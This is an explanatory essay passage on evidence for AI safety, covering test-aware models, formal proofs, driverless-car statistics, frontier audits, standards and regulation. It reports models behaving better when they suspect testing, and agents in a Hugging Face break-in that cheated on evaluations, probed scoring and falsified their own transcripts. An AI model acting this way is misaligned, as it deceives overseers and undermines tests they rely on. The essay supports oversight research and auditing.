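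Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as withholding information that a user would want. Covert actions became much rarer, but the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers varied this awareness, the models took fewer covert actions when it was higher, so part of the improvement came from the models' awareness that they might be being tested.

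Running more tests narrows the uncertainty about how a model behaves when it suspects a test, but not about how it behaves otherwise. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic or reuse real tasks, though better models are likely to be better at telling tests from real use. Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can also suppress the signals associated with recognising a test. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found that some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Outside testers who can only send a model questions cannot run this check.

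### What a proof guarantees

Formal verification avoids the sampling problem because a proof covers every permitted input. An engineer describes mathematically what a program does and a property it should have, such as never reading memory outside the space set aside for it. The engineer then writes a proof that the program has this property, and a small, well-studied program called a proof checker confirms each step. If the property is the right one and the description matches the real machine, no permitted input can violate the property, even one chosen by an attacker.

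The main difficulty with proofs about software used to be the labor they required. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after first repairing bugs that it found. It matters little that an AI model wrote the proofs, because the checker would reject a faulty one. But people do need to read carefully the statement of what has been proved. For instance, one result is that single-threaded test programs built from a library for a particular family of chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The result does not cover longer inputs, other chips or other kinds of failure.

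All 123 libraries are ordinary software, in which each line has a definite meaning that somebody chose, whereas a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) proved properties of small neural networks, with 300 artificial neurons each, that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Those properties could be written as statements about distances, speeds and angles. A frontier model is vastly larger, but a worse obstacle may be that nobody knows how to write "does not deceive its user" as a mathematical property of a model's outputs.

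The cleaning robot's manufacturer could prove that the control software never directs the mop to within 30 cm of a socket that the robot has detected, but no proof would establish that the detector, a trained network, recognises every socket in the office. Similarly, developers of frontier models can verify the software that is supposed to confine an agent. That would be strong evidence that the agent cannot get out through this software, whatever it tries, but no evidence about what it would do if it got out another way.

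### Driverless cars and the record of real use

Real use removes doubt about whether tests are realistic. In its case study of automated vehicles, the National Science and Technology Council said the Department of Transportation wanted rules that would permit more uses as evidence of safe operation accumulated.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a study by Kalra and Paddock from the RAND Corporation, uses the formula for clean tests to calculate how much evidence that takes. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no more deadly than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. Measuring driverless cars' death rate to within 20% would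 require recording about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are far more common, so evidence about them takes fewer miles to gather.

Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, has the best record. In a 2025 study, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human crash rates in the same cities. They compared similar kinds of road, gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, and corrected for injuries not reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes in which a pedestrian was hurt. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, had already found a similar gap in liability claims, which count only harm that the car's owner has to pay for. Waymo's cars led to two bodily injury claims in 25.3 million miles, where human drivers would have led to about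 26.

Only very large errors in the human benchmark could erase differences this large. Most objections concern how far the result extends. Waymo's own staff chose the corrections. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a new car with a sober driver would be a harder comparison. Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon, has repeatedly said that the mileage is too small to settle the question of deaths. Waymo's published record had reached 127 million miles by the end of September 2025. Even if nobody had died, that mileage would only have ruled out a death rate above 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human figure RAND used.

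A system with a low crash rate can also have a specific defect. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal and dangerous but seldom ends in a crash. Waymo fixed the defect with a software update. Because each update produces a slightly different system, it is unclear how many of the earlier miles still count as evidence of the current system's safety.

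Frontier models have no measure of use comparable to miles driven. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception. Without a figure for total use, this count does not give an incident rate. The cases could be rare events across an enormous amount of use, or a small part of a common problem that few companies report. Developers hold the usage records that would help distinguish between these possibilities.

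### What auditors can see

Outside assessors need access to what developers keep private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments still relied on public information and public products. When companies gave assessors more access, they usually did so under individual contracts with confidential terms, and could influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the assessors published.

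Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- AAL-1 is the peak of current practice. Auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about the properties of a particular system.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the whole company. The proposal makes this the near-term goal for the leading developers.
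- AAL-3 takes still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. The levels measure how well auditors can check a claim, so a dangerous model could in principle receive a very thorough audit. A change to a model or the software around it can also make the findings misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want audits to state the conditions under which they remain valid and to lapse automatically when those conditions fail.

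For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Public testing could not have supported that conclusion, because the public could not use the models.

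Access also allows outsiders to use a company's own evidence to dispute its conclusions. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very low catastrophic risk from automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that argument using non-public material and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. METR was judging the argument, so the risk could still be low.

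### Investigating an accident

About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR soon published a list of what independent investigators would need after such an event. OpenAI then invited METR in, and two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lets readers compare what the investigators received with what the list called for.

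| What METR wanted for a full investigation | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Freedom to run every model involved | No access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too |
| Complete records of what the agents did | About 1,300 transcripts, covering most of the relevant activity |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
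| Searches of training data to find the cause | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days |

Even so, the investigation changed the explanation of the incident. OpenAI had said that its agents were trying to steal the answers to the cybersecurity evaluation they were taking. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. It also found that the evaluation had contributed to the behaviour, because agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the required way.

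Agents could alter their own transcripts, a problem that aircraft investigators do not face with flight recorders. More than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. The falsifications METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out more skillful ones. The three investigators had far too much text to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose mistakes included overlooking a large amount of data and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the break-in, and METR could not rule out that the model had presented a misleading picture.

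METR took no payment from OpenAI, although it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It had its own funding, and reported commitments of around $71 million over the six months to August 2026. However, METR depended on OpenAI's permission. OpenAI set the dates under investigation, which excluded a later compromise of its own systems, and could remove non-public information from the published text. METR stated that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

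Two critics, Arnold and Llerena, objected that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. In remarks that Common Dreams reported, they called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony, like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents. METR's investigators say that while drafting their report, they worried it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They say this affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

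## Standards and the professional bodies behind them

METR and OpenAI had to negotiate what their investigation would cover. In older industries, a safety standard settles many such questions in advance. A committee of manufacturers, engineers and regulators agrees on what counts as competent practice and publishes the result, so customers and inspectors can check products against it. Standards are usually voluntary, but a law or contract can make them compulsory.

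Many of the relevant standards come from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. Their documents carry different weight. A technical report contains information but no mandatory requirements, according to the certification company Nemko. A technical specification can contain requirements, but the committee treats it as provisional because the technology is still changing or members cannot yet agree on a full standard. A full International Standard needs wide agreement among the national members.

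Rules also differ in how much they leave to the manufacturer. A prescriptive rule might require a cleaning robot to keep its mop 30 cm from every socket. An inspector can check that with a ruler, but the rule doesn't cover a robot that sprays water. A goal-based rule would require the manufacturer to show that the risk of electrocution is acceptably low. That covers the spraying robot too, but the inspector must be able to judge the manufacturer's argument, which is why goal-based regulation and safety cases usually go together.

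### Integrity levels

IEC 61508, first published in the late 1990s, is the general standard for functional safety, the part of a system's safety that depends on its control and protection functions working correctly. Engineers who follow it try first to design a hazard out, then to add protective devices, and only then to warn users. For the cleaning robot, that could mean a dry mop, a switch that cuts the current (the measure that functional safety covers), or a notice about sockets.

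The standard grades protective functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. Each level has a numerical target, which takes a different form for functions that rarely have to act.

| Level | Probability of failure each time the function has to act (at most once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (functions that act more often, or continuously) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
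| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers choose the level by working back from the risk they can tolerate. Suppose the mop would touch a live socket once in 20 years, and the manufacturer decides that it can tolerate one serious shock in 10,000 years. The safety switch may then fail in at most

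(1/10,000) ÷ (1/20) = 1/500

of the cases where it has to act, which puts it in SIL 2. By the rule for clean test runs, 1,500 trials without a failure would support that figure with 95% confidence.

By the same rule, showing a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour would take about 34,000 years of operation without a failure. For the strictest targets, engineers therefore calculate the rate from records of how relays, sensors and other parts fail, and add backup parts if the result is too high.

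This calculation works because the targets concern hardware that fails at random. *IEC 62061*, a guide to the related machinery standard by the automation company Pilz, gives the same hourly ranges for the first three levels and applies them to "dangerous random hardware failures". Software does not wear out. Its failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause, such as a design mistake, and recur until somebody removes it. For these failures, IEC 61508 requires stricter development methods at higher levels, and those methods depend on a written description of what the program should do.

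A learned component fits neither half of this scheme. If the robot's socket detector cannot recognise small white sockets, it will miss them even with a new camera. How often it fails will depend on how many such sockets the office has, so records of worn-out parts cannot be used to estimate its failure rate. The detector also learned its behaviour from training, so nobody wrote that behaviour down.

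### The first international report on AI and functional safety

ISO and the IEC took up the problem in January 2024 with *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually known by its number, TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) nevertheless adopted the text unchanged as an "Indian Standard" that June, so a document's title does not always indicate its force. According to TR 5469, mature functional safety standards did not yet deal with AI, and some explicitly forbade it.

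TR 5469 explains why the usual methods of verification and validation fail for machine learning. The choice of training data replaces the specification, so engineers cannot trace a particular behaviour to a particular requirement. Protections also interfere with each other, whereas engineers of ordinary software try to keep them separate so that they can check each one on its own. For example, adding photographs of floor sockets to a socket detector's training data may make it worse at recognising wall sockets. Testers can use the structure of ordinary code to decide what to test, but the structure of a neural network gives them little help. Replacing a sensor with one that has a slightly different voltage can cause distributional shift, and retraining the model to cope produces an untested system.

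The report covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for developing safety functions. It grades uses from A to D by how directly the AI can affect safety. The robot examples below are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions possible | A detector that lifts the mop away from sockets |
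| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A model that tells staff when a sensor is failing |
| B1 | Development tool for a function that can make automated decisions | A model that writes the code for lifting the mop |
| B2 | Development tool, with no automated decisions possible | A model that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A route planner that affects how often the switch has to act |
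| D | Separate enough to have no effect on safety | A chatbot that runs in its own isolated software |

A second scale classifies the technology. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing standards, such as a simple formula whose parameters they set by hand. Class II covers AI that existing standards don't fully address but for which suitable additional methods are available. For Class III, the committee knew of no methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently. One product can contain more than one class. The software libraries under a neural network may be Class I, for example, while the network itself is Class II or III.

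The report allows Class III technology only at level D, where separation keeps it from affecting safety. Level D is also the only level at which a model may keep learning in use. This advice is sensible for a chatbot in a cleaning robot but much harder to apply to a capable agent. The committee's example of separation is a "sandbox", and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated.

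Putting a person in charge does not always help. In the report's example, a driver who has not noticed black ice takes over from an autonomous car because they do not understand why it is driving so carefully.

A technical specification, TS 22440, is to follow in three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. According to ISO/IEC's project records, the committee registered Parts 1 and 2 in May 2024. Part 3 had reached a committee draft, on which comments closed on 11 April 2026. The committee still had to deal with those comments and approve a final text. The international committees thus began drafting general requirements for AI in safety functions only in 2024, nearly eight years after the White House asked for a mature field, and these requirements will be provisional when they appear.

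### Vehicles, aircraft and medical devices

Some industries have moved faster, mostly by extending existing standards. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers self-driving vehicles. It is goal-based, requiring the developer to produce a safety case that addresses the standard's long lists of hazards and pitfalls, but setting no maximum crash rate or number of test miles. Philip Koopman, who has criticised the use of Waymo's mileage to draw firm conclusions about deaths, led the drafting.

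ISO/PAS 8800 followed in 2024 as a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue relatively quickly to meet an urgent need. ISO (2024) built it around the existing safety engineering of road vehicles and included a part on applying ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, to AI. Car makers also have ISO 21448, which covers harm from the limits of a system's performance even when nothing has broken. That description fits the socket detector well, and it also fits Waymo's cars when they drove past stopped school buses.

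The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been working together since 2019 on a process for certifying machine learning in aircraft. They started with models that finish learning before they enter service, which avoids one of the hardest problems, certifying models that keep learning while in use.

The medical standard has the clearest limits. ISO/TS 24971-2, which ISO (2026) published in June, explains how to apply the established risk management process for medical devices to those that use machine learning. It "does not apply" to devices that use large language models or generative AI. A manufacturer can use it for a model that looks for tumours in scans, but not for one that discusses the scans with a doctor.

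The exclusion is reasonable, since a committee should not claim to have guidance that it lacks. But as a result, the progress in product standards since 2016 largely does not cover general-purpose models.

### Risk levels for frontier models

Frontier developers set their own levels, the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) reports that recent models had crossed thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which triggered stronger deployment and security safeguards.

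These thresholds resemble integrity levels, but they describe how much harm a model could do, whereas an integrity level limits how often a protection may fail. A company's framework may require a model of a certain capability to have a filter against requests about weapons, but it does not normally specify how often the filter may let one through.

As a rough illustration of the missing number, if determined people made 50 serious attempts a year to get help with a biological weapon, and the developer's limit were one success in 100 years, the filter could miss only one attempt in 5,000. Even this number would be unreliable, because an attacker can keep rewording a request until one version works, whereas a relay's failure rate does not depend on anyone's intent. TR 5469 covers how to achieve functional safety in the presence of AI-specific security threats, but not how to control the malicious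 acts themselves.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, calls the measurement science of AI safety "still relatively immature" in its *Issue Brief* on safety evaluations. In October 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute judged that AI capability had outpaced several risk practices.

### What California and the European Union require

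Lawmakers have not supplied the missing numbers either. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must explain how the company incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and let employees report serious dangers.

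The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it meets its legal duties. Companies that sign the chapter on safety and security agree to define levels of risk, decide in advance which levels they will accept, assess each of their most capable models, and send a report to the EU's AI Office. They also agree to use independent evaluators in many cases and to report serious incidents. They must consider the four risks that OpenAI lists in its framework: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

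Both systems are goal-based, but unusually, the company chooses much of the goal. A factory owner using IEC 61508 also has to decide what risk is tolerable, but can draw on guidance from regulators and decades of industrial practice. Frontier developers have little comparable guidance. SB 53 requires them to explain how they use existing standards, which is a modest requirement because so few standards fit.

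Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, an assessment of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, defend the law's approach as a way of learning. Regulating too early may entrench a bad policy, while waiting too long may leave people exposed. Under SB 53, companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies have the power to check it. That evidence can then inform later rules. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

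The "verify" half is less developed. According to Singer and colleagues, California still has to strengthen its evaluation system, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. These are basic questions to leave open a year after a law has passed, though the law's supporters could answer that waiting to settle them would have produced no evidence.

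Three people who worked on the assessment have since taken jobs elsewhere in this small field. One contributor joined Anthropic, an adviser joined OpenAI, and another contributor now works at the state office that receives the incident reports. All three finished their work on the assessment before moving.

### The industry's own standards body

The companies also want to write standards themselves. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its name was reported later that month as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. By late September, they hoped to launch without that oversight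 at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

A Chinese account of that reporting, 李佳's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives more detail. The White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly objected. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The new body would support outside testing before deployment, write rules for reporting incidents, explain how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself, or how it would share that work with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre.

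The planners' model is FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and can overrule it. A body without government oversight would be weaker, because it would have neither compulsory membership nor a federal regulator behind it. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry also worried that standards written by three leading companies would keep competitors out.

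Even so, the plan could give the field a body of knowledge and an examination, which it now lacks, because certified auditors would need both. That would bring frontier AI closer to having the "educated professionals" of the 2016 report.

### How far the two professions have come together

Recommendation 19 called on AI professionals and safety professionals to work together. The best evidence that they do is the drafting of TS 22440. ISO/IEC's AI committee prepared the 2024 report that preceded it, but BSI, the British standards body, says that TS 22440 is being written by a joint working group with experts from the AI committee and from the IEC's functional safety committee, which maintains the older standards. In Germany, DIN's project page lists the national functional safety committee as responsible for Part 1.

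TR 5469 draws on both safety engineering and machine learning research. Its 159 references include data guidance from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, an association of safety engineers with a working group on autonomous systems, and papers from machine learning conferences, one co-written by Zico Kolter of Gray Swan. The report discusses reward hacking and safe exploration, two of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Its example of reward hacking is a camera that is rewarded for detecting people and so follows them around, missing what happens elsewhere. The report suggests using an independent system to check whether the reward was deserved.

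Machine learning practitioners and safety engineers still use the same words differently. The committee warned readers that "validation" in machine learning means checking whether a model has settled enough to stop training. A team could therefore report a successful validation without having done what a safety engineer calls validation.

Workshops began bringing the groups together soon after the 2016 report. WAISE, a workshop on AI safety engineering, has met since 2018 alongside SAFECOMP, a conference for safety engineers. SafeAI began the next year at the annual conference of AAAI, the society that had called for the new discipline in its reply to the White House. TR 5469 lists a SafeAI paper on self-driving cars among its references, so at least some of this work has reached the people who write standards.

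The University of York has gone further in turning the combined knowledge into a method. AMLAS, which York researchers published in 2021, guides engineers through a safety case for a machine-learned component. They start from what the component must do in the whole system and turn this into requirements for the model. For the socket detector, one requirement might be a limit on the share of sockets it misses at two metres. They then justify the data, training, verification and installation, with an argument and evidence at every stage. Ibrahim Habli, who helped design AMLAS, is among the York critics of frontier safety cases. AMLAS helps explain their complaint, because its first step requires a system with a known job. York also has a government-funded doctoral centre for the safety of AI systems, which took its first students in 2024.

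The institutions for frontier AI are newer and have weaker links to standards. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, mainly for researchers and people who work on AI policy and ethics. IEEE, the society of electrical and electronics engineers, has standards on automated driving and on how autonomous systems should fail safely, but these too suit defined products better than general-purpose models. The people reportedly under consideration to lead or advise the new industry authority included former officials, an investor, Beth Barnes of METR and the AI researcher Paul Christiano. None of the people named came from functional safety, though the list was provisional and the planners had not yet approached everyone on it.

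Qualifications show the same division. A functional safety engineer can take a course and an examination from a certification company such as TÜV Rheinland, which also expects several years of relevant experience. People enter frontier AI safety through doctorates, fellowships and jobs at the developers, and they generally don't need a qualification. This may suit research, where the important ideas are still changing, but it works less well for deployment decisions, because an outsider has no simple way to tell whether the person who approved a model's safety case was competent to judge it.
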